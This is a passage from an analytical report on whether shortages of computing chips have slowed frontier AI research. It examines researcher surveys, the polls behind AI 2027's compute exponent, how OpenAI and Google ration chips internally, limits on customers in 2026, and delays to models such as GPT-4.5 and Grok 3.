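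Other surveys have asked hypothetical questions about compute. Gelles and colleagues mention one from 2019 in which most experts expected progress to rise by at least half if compute were unlimited. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys authors at the main AI conferences, asked how AI capabilities would differ if the past supply of researchers, data, compute, funding or algorithms had been different. The answers are guesses about the whole field over many years, not about a shortage at a handful of labs. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round, mainly covers forecasts of how fast AI will advance and how good or bad the results will be.

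### Interviews with people who build large models

Interviews reach far fewer people, but ones closer to the frontier. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company had 30 digital copies who worked 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much research labour, while compute kept growing at its usual pace.

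The five interviewees thought that a 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, though they stressed how unsure they were. Even a 20-fold gain would leave most of the new labour idle, and most of the interviewees said it would be waiting for experiments to run.

That answer concerns a hypothetical future in which labour is so plentiful that something else is bound to run short. Only one of the five said that compute was already the limit. This researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, and so didn't expect enormous gains from more labour. Another said that adapting finished models to special tasks takes little compute and was limited instead by a shortage of skilled people.

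The interviewees also estimated separately how much the company would gain from fewer bugs, better priorities, smaller experiments and other improvements. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) multiplied these gains together and got about 14 on average, compared with about 5 when the same people estimated the total directly. Because the two results differ by a factor of almost three within the same conversation, these estimates are too rough to support fine distinctions.

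A shortage of computing power also hurts a lab less if it can learn more from small experiments. Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments were already standard, and that coding time, rather than chips, usually limits them. But some methods only work at scale. One researcher suggested that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

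Some major advances needed little computing power in their published experiments, which is good evidence on the other side. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times less than xAI used for Grok 4. The experiments were similarly small for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and for multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model writes its answer. These advances are famous because they brought large improvements, which are the easiest to see in a small test. The many minor improvements that labs now keep secret may be much harder to spot without big runs.

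For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, four of whom had helped develop large models at frontier labs or leading open-source projects. All eight said that writing and fixing code took a lot of time. Three thought that a lack of compute might hinder the automation of research, because labs would rather use spare chips for experiments and bigger models than for running AI assistants. The other five didn't raise this concern.

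The long hours researchers spend coding don't prove that labour is the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that while one team at a lab writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. Each researcher can therefore be busy debugging all day while the company has too few chips for the experiments that are ready to run. Running experiments also took serious work for Owen's interviewees who worked at large scale. One kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and painstakingly worked out how to submit them. Interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned this work.

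### The polls behind the exponent of 0.43

Economists often model research speed as proportional to compute raised to a power *a*, so cutting compute by a factor of *k* makes research *k*ᵃ times slower. If *a* = 0.43, a lab with one-fifth of the compute would need about two years (5^0.43 ≈ 2) to find the algorithmic improvements it would otherwise have found in one.

The figure of 0.43 comes from two informal polls behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, wanted to know how fast a lab would advance if its researchers worked 30 times faster with the same chips. Each piece of work would then get only a thirtieth of the usual compute, so the answer depends on how much worse researchers do with less compute.

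The first poll, on Twitter, had 185 respondents. Their median estimate was that ten times the compute would speed up their research by between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the upper end of that range. The second poll was of six AI safety researchers on Slack. They expected to work 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and at 60 per cent of their current speed with a tenth of it. Individual answers to the latter question ranged from 20 to 100 per cent.

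Kokotajlo and Lifland got from these answers to their estimate in four steps.

1. They started from the 60 per cent. Since 0.1^0.22 ≈ 0.6, this corresponds to an exponent of 0.22.
2. They lowered it to 40 per cent, because they thought that researchers at frontier labs depend more on compute than the people in either poll. This raises the exponent to 0.40. They call this step speculation.
3. They extended the estimate from ten times less compute to thirty times less, and put the speed at about 22 per cent.
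4. A team that works 30 times faster, at 22 per cent efficiency, makes 6.6 times the progress, which they rounded to 7.

Working back from the rounded 7 gives 0.43, so nearly half of the exponent comes from the paper's adjustment for frontier staff rather than from respondents' answers. The direction of the adjustment is sensible, since safety researchers often work on small models, but its size is a guess.

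The table shows how much depends on it. The third column uses the fivefold cut. The last column covers the lab from the first section, which could get only 30,000 of the 50,000 chips it wanted.

| Basis | Exponent | Slowdown with five times less compute | Speed with 30,000 chips instead of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, ten times more compute | 0.07 | 1.1 times | 96% |
| Slack poll, ten times less compute | 0.22 | 1.4 times | 89% |
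| Twitter poll, top of the median range | 0.30 | 1.6 times | 86% |
| Authors' figure for frontier staff | 0.40 | 1.9 times | 82% |
| Working back from the rounded 7 | 0.43 | 2.0 times | 80% |
| Square root, a common assumption | 0.50 | 2.2 times | 77% |

The first two rows come from the same six people and should match if a single exponent applies. These people thought that losing compute would hurt them considerably and that gaining it would hardly help, which is plausible for someone who already has about as much as they can use. The difference matters for the history of the shortage because labs that complain of too few chips are talking about compute they never had. The two polls disagree about extra compute, with the Twitter answers implying an exponent of up to 0.30 and the Slack answers implying 0.07. With an exponent of 0.43, ten times the compute would make research 2.7 times as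 fast, which is above the median of both polls. If frontier labs have queues of useful experiments, they are in a different position from most of the people who answered, and the higher exponent may apply to them, but the polls can't show whether it does.

All these figures are about the speed of research and leave out the direct effect of a smaller final training run, which makes a model worse even if the methods are the same. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, also relies on a poll of researchers for its figure on experiment compute. The project warns that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

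Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go, with the same compute, if everyone at the company were as good as its best researchers rather than its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times. They attributed a little over threefold to better judgement about which experiments to run. At an exponent of 0.43, a lab would need about 70 times as many chips to get the same gain from chips alone. No lab could staff itself entirely with researchers as good as its best, but the answers suggest that lab insiders who want more chips also think a lot of compute goes to experiments that a better researcher would have skipped.

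### Why academics and lab staff may answer differently

In CSET's survey, academics and industry researchers reported similar chip-hours for their most demanding projects and similar levels of concern about the future. These results don't support explaining the gap between the survey and the interviews by saying that universities have few chips and companies have many. Concern was associated with how much compute a person used, wherever they worked. Few of the industry respondents can have come from frontier labs, since only 84 of them worked at companies with more than 500 employees, and that group includes all other kinds of large firms.

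Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. One respondent to CSET's survey wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this never has to abandon a project for lack of compute, because the shortage has already affected their choice of project. The survey therefore understates how much compute shapes academic research. At the same time, people who like building very large models go to work where the chips are, and unsurprisingly they always want more.

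Universities and frontier labs are short of different things. A university department can't match the salaries that AI companies pay, and a doctoral student's project may need only a few chips. A frontier lab can hire almost anyone if it pays enough, but it can't get a 100,000-chip cluster next month at any ordinary price. Still, the enormous salaries that labs pay a few researchers are a sign that good people are scarce for them too.

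Answers also depend on whether people are describing their own team or the whole company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lab's best team would go only about 1.5 times as fast if it had all of the company's compute instead of a fifth, because it would still need time to write code between experiments. Members of that team might well say that five times the compute would make little difference to their own work. The gain could be larger if the whole company had five times the compute, because many teams could each run the experiments they had ready. Conversely, a researcher whose experiment is near the bottom of the queue feels the shortage strongly, even if the company would have learned little from running it.

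Respondents' interests probably explain less. When CSET ran its survey, the US government was considering a national AI research resource, with proposals totalling $2.25 billion. Academics therefore had a strong reason to say they badly needed chips, but most still put talent first. In another question, academic and industry respondents chose from a list of things the government could provide, and 268 picked computing resources, second only to grant money, which 325 picked. Staff at frontier labs have more to gain from the idea that chips are the limit, since many hold shares in companies that must persuade investors to pay for data centres. However, the insiders in these studies spoke anonymously, and several named other limits without being pressed.

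A survey that asked a few hundred frontier-lab staff the same question about compute would settle much of this. So far, the largest group of identified frontier-lab staff in any of these polls is the eight friends who answered the question about talent.

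## How labs divide scarce computing power among their own projects

When a lab has fewer chips than its teams want, its managers have to refuse some requests. These refusals are better evidence of a shortage than speeches to investors, because they drive away customers and researchers and stop projects. But every organisation with a budget refuses requests, and a lab may limit its customers to protect its research. The refusals are therefore evidence about AI progress only when it is clear who lost the chips and who got them.

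### Who decides

OpenAI's leaders reset each team's compute budget every quarter. Between those meetings, a team with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond its budget, and senior managers approve or refuse. Kahn (2024) described this system in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, based on accounts from people familiar with it. Greg Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about how to share it.

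Decisions about how to divide Google's computing power reach its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that he spent an hour every week on compute, with figures for each project and team. The cloud business and the internal teams plan their needs in advance, and Google treats anything it has promised a customer by contract as "sacrosanct".

Google Brain, one of two AI labs that Google merged in 2023, had used an internal market instead. Each researcher received credits to buy chip time at a price that moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and spent those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Los Angeles Times. Google was therefore rationing compute before the shortages of recent years, so rationing alone doesn't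 show that chips had become scarce.

To get the most from a fixed number of chips, a lab would divide them so that one more chip added the same value in every use. Suppose that serving customers with *s* chips is worth *a* ln *s* to the lab and research with *r* chips is worth *b* ln *r*, so each doubling of *s* or *r* adds a fixed value. The lab then does best by giving research a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of its chips. With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and 100 chips, research gets 75. If a popular product doubles *a* while the lab's stock grows to 400 chips, research's share falls to 60 per cent, but its number of chips rises to 240. Had *a* stayed the same, research would have got 300.

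In practice, chips are harder to move between serving users and training models. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American (*What is the AI compute crunch*) that serving peaks when people are awake, while training runs continuously. Idle serving chips can run small experiments at night, but not a training run that takes weeks or months. Managers can also see today's sales but have to guess what research will be worth years from now.

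### OpenAI's split between research and serving

The best figures are for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with $3 billion going to training and $2 billion to research. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI projected OpenAI's R&D spending and cites reports of a total bill of $16 billion. The difference is a rough figure for serving.

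| Year | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 56% |

R&D's share in 2024 would be 69 per cent if research had cost only the $1 billion the press reported, and 77 per cent under the three-year assumption from the first section. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but there is no public breakdown of that sum. Heim, without naming a company, mentioned reports that put R&D at about 60 per cent.

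These figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI thinks these chips might add around 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, and at most 50 per cent. If they all count as serving, research accounted for 45 per cent of the 2025 total, or 38 per cent at the upper bound.

If research had kept its 2024 share of OpenAI's compute budget, it would have received about $11.8 billion in 2025 instead of $9 billion. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, OpenAI's research went about 13 per cent slower than it would have with $11.8 billion. This is probably an upper estimate, because customers help to pay for the chips, and with fewer of them OpenAI would have had a smaller budget, even if research got a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on inference.

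The annual totals could also hide squeezes in which a popular launch took chips from research for a few weeks. Epoch AI's $4 billion estimate wouldn't show them, because Epoch assumed that spending on inference followed revenue. Brockman has suggested that such squeezes happened. According to Gizmodo, he said in a company video that demand for products such as image generation had made it hard to launch features and invest in research. Gizmodo's writer thought this sounded like an excuse for losing ground to competitors, and OpenAI followed the video with an infographic on how more compute leads to more revenue. Still, Brockman is a senior executive who said directly that research lost out to customers, and his account fits the fall in the research share.

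### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One person told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how this share would be calculated. It could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

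Even on the generous reading, OpenAI promised only a fifth of the compute it had in 2023. The company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of that year, so the promise came to about 20,000. That would have been around 5 per cent of its computing power at the end of 2024 and just over 1 per cent at the end of 2025. The shares would have been higher if "secured" included chips on order.

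About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 per cent. It had an ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

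Internal politics seem to have made the team's compute shortage worse. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. Five sources said that the team had more trouble getting compute afterwards, while another said it had had trouble from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after both leaders had left, and Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

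The sources were anonymous and some may have resented the company, but they agreed with one another on the main point and with Leike's public account. Safety research clearly got less compute than OpenAI had promised. Nobody has documented where the promised chips went instead. They may have helped other researchers build more capable models, in which case any effect on AI capabilities would have been to speed them up. The shortfall was partly a matter of priorities, since OpenAI could have kept its promise by taking chips from another team, though keeping it would have been much easier with plenty of chips.

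### Google's disputes

Google owned more AI chips than any other company at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, its AI lab, used roughly 1.6 million of these, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies using Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. DeepMind researchers therefore compete for chips with cloud customers and services such as search, as well as with one another.

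Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, has said that a lack of compute contributed to its 2023 merger with Google Brain. He told an interviewer that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, Fortune (2026) reported. Google was also pooling its talent to catch up with ChatGPT. Hassabis took charge of the merged lab, so he had reason to present the merger as necessary. The merger gave Google's main model more compute, but Brain's researchers lost much of their freedom to use chips as they liked.

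Former Google researcher Andrew Dai told Bloomberg that in 2024 the company paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run, and that some people gave up on their projects altogether. This is the clearest public account of a chip shortage stopping experiments at a frontier lab, but it rests on the memory of one former employee, who now runs a startup. Even if he is right, the computing power went to the training run instead, and Google evidently thought that worthwhile. Any harm to Google's progress would have come later, if one of the abandoned projects would have improved the next model.

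Dai also said the shortage affects which ideas people try. In the summer of 2025 he showed Gemini photos of a board game and asked who was winning. It couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. He decided he would never get enough compute at Google to fix this and left to found Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning. He said people who stay often choose short-term questions that might help the next Gemini, because that makes it easier to get chips.

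Another former DeepMind researcher, Ioannis Antonoglou, wanted more compute for post-training, the stage that adapts a model after its main training run. He believed the next big advances would come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and left in 2024 to pursue it. The leading labs have since made reinforcement learning a major part of training. Google may have lost time by giving this work too little compute, but it had the chips and chose to use them for other projects.

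The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026, in the article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, that Google's most valued staff also fight over compute. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The cut may not have been his only reason for leaving. Because the compute went to another Google project, the cut may not have set back Google's research as a whole until Shazeer left.

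People who spoke to the Journal said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he considers important, and that Hassabis has complained that long-term research gets too little. Both reports suggest that the shortage at Google mainly affects work whose results are years away. That could slow progress several years from now without affecting the current race.

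Pichai's account makes the competition with customers for computing power look less severe. In October 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in the interview *Sundar Pichai*, that Google's cloud business was at any given moment giving up short-term revenue to support frontier AI. He gave no figure for the loss, as Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* noted. Cloud revenue in the second quarter was still up 82 per cent from a year earlier, at $24.8 billion. Kantrowitz had asked him about doubts over Google's commitment to frontier AI, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

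The researchers and Pichai can both be right if Google gives Gemini's main development priority over new cloud customers, and existing customers priority over more speculative research. Pichai said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that not all of the pressure on researchers is bad, because limits inspire creativity and more efficient algorithms. He may be right about some projects, but he also has a reason to defend the limits, since he sets them.

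### Compute as a recruiting offer

Labs also use compute to attract and keep researchers. Anna Goldie said that DeepMind offered her more compute when she was about to leave to found a startup, Ricursive Intelligence. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that people who join the big training run are offered compute and promotion, while those who don't are left without chips.

Meta made the offer on a larger scale in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was hiring for a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" and offered recruits very large pay packages. According to Epoch AI, about half of Meta's AI compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025, and Meta then shifted its priorities further towards it. This gave the new lab more compute for research, taken partly from Meta's other uses and partly from new cloud contracts.

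There is less public evidence of rationing within Microsoft. The most useful account is still Amy Hood's. She said the company gave research computing power that could have gone to cloud customers, but only after supplying products such as Copilot.

Companies offer researchers compute because researchers care about it. But a chip promised to one team comes out of another's allocation, so these offers are better evidence of status inside a lab than of its total supply. Goldie said that her startup, which has raised $335 million, obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay. Several other former Google researchers also said they had better access to compute as founders. For projects of that size, the obstacle had been Google's priorities, since founders with enough money could find chips elsewhere. A frontier training run is far larger, and the same founders might have had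 much more trouble finding a hundred times as many chips.

### Limits on customers

Customers went short more visibly in early 2026. The table lists the main measures and what each probably meant for research.

| 2026 | Measure | Effect on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| From mid-February | Frequent outages at Anthropic | Probably protected, at least in part |
| Late March | Anthropic subscribers used up their allowance faster at peak hours | Probably protected |
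| Spring | Anthropic stopped some outside tools, such as OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions | Little, if any |
| March | OpenAI announced the closure of Sora | Video work lost; language models may have gained |
| Early April | OpenAI began charging business users of Codex, its coding agent, by the token | Little, if any |
| 10 and 20 April | GitHub, which Microsoft owns, limited use of its Copilot coding assistant and then stopped new subscriptions | Unclear |

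AI companies may limit use even when they have enough chips. A subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much, Heim explained, so the company can lose money on heavy users who pay a flat monthly price. OpenAI's change to Codex billing and Anthropic's block on outside tools fit this explanation.

The timing of usage limits helps show whether a company is saving money or short of chips. A company that only wants to save money has no reason to vary its limits by time of day, but one that has run out of chips needs to reduce use at the busiest hours. Anthropic's changes to its limits are consistent with a shortage of chips. It tightened them at peak times, when some subscribers found that a five-hour allowance lasted 20 minutes, and temporarily doubled the allowance at quiet times, as The Decoder reported.

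The outages are even stronger evidence, since no company wants them. Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95 per cent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for about 23 hours. The usual standard for cloud companies, 99.99 per cent, allows about 13 minutes over the same period. In April the service was failing for around 30 minutes a day, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times.

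During those months Anthropic was almost certainly still running a large research programme. Epoch AI estimates it had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used even a third of them for research, that was 400,000, more than the 300,000 or so it later rented at Colossus 1. Anthropic could probably have ended the outages by using those chips to serve customers. Either it couldn't switch them over quickly enough or it decided that research was worth more than the customers it was losing.

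The extra allowance at quiet times also suggests that Anthropic's researchers were not desperate for chips, since the lab would otherwise have given them the spare capacity at night. This evidence is weak, though, because research jobs that stop every morning are awkward to run, and Anthropic may have lent its researchers some of those chips as well.

Anthropic could also have reduced demand by raising prices, without taking computing power from research. Heim thinks AI companies prefer usage limits because everyone can still use the product. The Decoder noted that higher prices would also be risky while the companies are competing for users. Part of the shortage therefore fell on subscribers, who got worse service.

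OpenAI gave up a whole product when it closed Sora. The app and website were due to go offline on 26 April and the version for developers in September. Some of Sora's chips were to go to tools that ran on a new model codenamed Spud, and Codex was growing to 4 million weekly users. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a second-hand summary of an interview with Brockman, describes the change differently, as a move of compute from video to the "inference-model branch" of OpenAI's technology. The Chinese word for inference also means reasoning, so Brockman was probably talking about developing reasoning models, not just serving customers. If so, some research gained compute from the closure.

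According to the same summary, OpenAI had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, and lacked the compute to support both at once. This is stronger evidence of scarcity than the closure of a video app, which OpenAI might have shut down anyway if it was expensive to run and earned little.

GitHub blamed its first limits on rapid growth, intensive use and many people using the service at once. Heavy simultaneous use strains capacity, so cost was probably not the only reason for the limits. If a product at the front of Microsoft's queue for chips had to turn away new customers, research teams further back may have gone short too, unless Microsoft had changed the order since January.

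## Delayed training runs and releases

A new AI model can be late for three reasons. The lab may have to wait for chips before it can start training. It may start on time but have to repeat the run or let it go on much longer than planned. Or it may finish the model but lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it. This last kind of delay mostly hurts customers, since the lab's own researchers can already use the model.

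Labs seldom say when they plan to start or finish a training run. The planned dates that become public usually come from executives' promises or unnamed employees, and a missed date shows only that the estimate was too optimistic.

### GPT-4.5's staggered release

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to subscribers of its $200-a-month Pro plan. Sam Altman had planned to release it to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, on the same day. He said in a post, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says his company is 'out of GPUs'* (2025), that the company had run out of graphics processors, the chips most labs use for AI. OpenAI planned to install "tens of thousands" more the following week and then give Plus subscribers access, an expected delay of about a week.

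Outsiders could see signs of the shortage. TechSpot (2025) noted that ChatGPT had been answering slowly in the weeks before the launch. Altman blamed the shortage on the company's growth, writing that "it's hard to perfectly predict growth surges that lead to GPU shortages".

The model's size also mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for its standard model, GPT-4o, and had not decided whether to keep selling GPT-4.5 to software developers because it cost so much to run. If those prices roughly reflect the computing power each model uses, the chips that served one GPT-4.5 user could have served at least 15 GPT-4o users. OpenAI could probably have released a smaller model to everyone at once. Training was already over, so the week's wait delayed customers' access but not research.

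### Orion and the path to GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was already late when it ran into that shortage. OpenAI called it Orion internally and seems to have started it as GPT-5. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, expected the model in mid-2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechSpot summarised that December. By then OpenAI had worked on it for about 18 months and done at least two training runs.

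The Journal's sources gave several reasons for the delay. The first run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take a very long time and cost far more. OpenAI also concluded that the public internet didn't have enough varied, high-quality text to make the model noticeably better than its predecessor. It began paying people to write code and solve maths problems, but a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need about five months to produce a billion tokens, and GPT-4 was trained on an estimated 13 trillion. More than two dozen senior people also left OpenAI in 2024. Altman had blamed the delay on work on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

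Of these causes, the slow first run looks most like a shortage of chips, but a lab can have a slow run for other reasons. The time a run takes is

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *f* × *u*),

where *C* is the number of operations the run needs, *N* the number of chips, *f* the top speed of each chip and *u* the fraction of that speed the lab achieves in practice. GPT-4.5's team was aiming for ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2×10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose it had 50,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30 per cent of top speed the run takes about five months. If hardware faults and bad software cut that to 10 per cent, it takes fifteen months, and the lab would need 150,000 chips to finish in five.

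In a conversation with Altman about training GPT-4.5, a member of the team recalled that the estimated time to completion had kept shifting, from about two years to "something tangible". The big improvement came when engineers fixed several problems. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who annotated the conversation, concluded that training had begun far below its predicted speed and that the team kept improving it during the run. Better engineering with the chips the team had accounted for most of the time saved.

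Compute caused some of the trouble, since no single cluster was big enough and the team had to split the run across several. If Microsoft's expectation was realistic, the whole delay to February 2025 was about eight months. Nobody has said how long splitting the run took, so its share of the delay is unknown.

Altman announced GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together in February 2025 (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*), and GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller training run to better returns from post-training. Labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as on post-training. From about September 2024, new reasoning techniques made extra post-training far more useful. A lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training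 and $2 million on post-training could triple its post-training for another $4 million and gain at least as much as from tripling its pre-training for another $400 million. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques could match GPT-4.5's performance with only $20 million of pre-training.

OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the experiment compute or the post-training data. OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5 because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. If Epoch is right, a shortage of compute made GPT-5 smaller than it might have been, and OpenAI accepted the smaller model to avoid a longer delay. But Epoch inferred this from outside OpenAI and didn't say which of the three limits mattered most.

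### xAI and its Colossus clusters

The clearest cases of training held up by a lack of chips come from xAI, founded by Elon Musk in 2023. In April 2024, Musk said that a shortage of advanced chips was hampering the training of Grok 2, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). He expected training to finish by May. In July he postponed the release to August, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). xAI released the model around then.

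The delay was about three months, and Musk's statement is the only evidence linking it to chips. He had said training would end in May, so some of that time may have been spent on ordinary testing. xAI may also have been short of money. Data Center Dynamics cited a report that the company was seeking $3 billion at the time, and said it rented much of its training capacity from Oracle. A chip shortage is still a plausible explanation, because buyers were waiting three to four months for H100s in early 2024, and a company that ordered late could easily have lost three months.

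Musk said that Grok 3 would need 100,000 H100s, compared with about 20,000 for Grok 2 (15,000 according to Windows Central). In May 2024 he told investors that he wanted a supercomputer of that size running by the autumn of 2025, NDTV reported. But xAI began training on its new cluster, Colossus, in July 2024. It probably used only part of the machine at first, since Musk announced in early September that all 100,000 chips were online, according to Fortune (2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived, according to Lockwood's separate page on the cluster.

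Waiting for Colossus was faster than training on the chips xAI already had. Elon Musk said in a post that Grok 3's pre-training used ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. If Grok 2 took two months on 20,000 chips, Grok 3 would have taken 20 months on those chips at the same efficiency, but four months on Colossus's 100,000. Even after waiting four months for Colossus to be built, xAI would have finished a year earlier.

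The actual wait was shorter. If xAI was ready to start Grok 3 in May, when it expected to finish Grok 2, it waited about two months for Colossus to begin training in July. This is an estimate, because nobody outside the company knows when Grok 3's design was ready.

A chip shortage explains less of the delay to xAI's Grok 3. Musk had promised the model by December 2024, but xAI released it the following February, according to The AI Report's *Retrospective*. By then, xAI's Colossus cluster had been running for months. TMTPost's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) mentioned xAI's small team as one possible reason, and noted that Anthropic and Google were also late with new models. It also suggested that bigger training runs might no longer be improving models as much as before. A shortage of large clusters could also have delayed several labs at once, but H100 rents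 had been falling throughout 2024.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with Grok 5. Musk had planned to launch it by the end of 2025, according to R&D World. Colossus 2, the cluster meant to train it, started up in January 2026, and Musk called it the first gigawatt-scale cluster. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported that the local grid couldn't supply enough power, so xAI had to buy a mothballed power plant in the neighbouring state. Musk expected the site to draw 1.5 gigawatts by April, but in September Epoch AI's ranking of the largest data centres still put it at about 946 megawatts.

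A late cluster may therefore have delayed Grok 5 by some weeks or months, but xAI was also using its chips for other things. According to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), Musk posted in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. In May the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. By August the target for Grok 5 was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models. xAI is letting a competitor use 300,000 H100-equivalents while its own flagship is a year late, so a shortage of chips is not its only problem.

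### Behemoth

Meta planned Behemoth as the largest of its Llama 4 models and released the smaller ones in April 2025. According to Nusca (2025), summarising the Wall Street Journal in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, Meta postponed Behemoth to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve its abilities substantially. Meta never publicly committed to a date, and there is no public record of the model's release.

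Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more compute to train Behemoth than went into most leading models of the time, and more than three times as much as went into GPT-4. It also notes that Behemoth didn't clearly beat other labs' best models on benchmarks. With more chips, Meta might have tested more ways to fix the model, but nothing in the reports suggests that a shortage was the problem.

### Late data centres

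A lab can't start a large training run on time if the data centre for it isn't finished. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of the data centres it was developing for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labour and materials (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028*, 2025). Oracle denied the report and said it had agreed its timetable with OpenAI. On an earnings call, its chief executive said that its largest site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, was on track and had already received 96,000 Blackwell chips (Stocktwits, *Oracle Stock Draws Investor Attention After Buildout Of Some Data Centers*).

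At least 47 large American data centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to figures from the research company RegLayer that the Financial Times used and Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) repeated. Fakti.bg's *US $10 trillion AI infrastructure boom is cracking* reported that several Oracle sites for OpenAI were among the delayed projects. The Week's *Data centers* reported that Oracle also issued a force majeure notice for a project in New Mexico after regulators blocked its gas pipeline. Such notices protect a company when events outside its control prevent it from meeting a contract.

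Some of the larger figures are doubtful. In the spring, several news outlets claimed that half of the American data centre capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced the claim to a Bloomberg article that other outlets had repeated in stronger terms. They work for SemiAnalysis, which counts data centres by going through individual filings.

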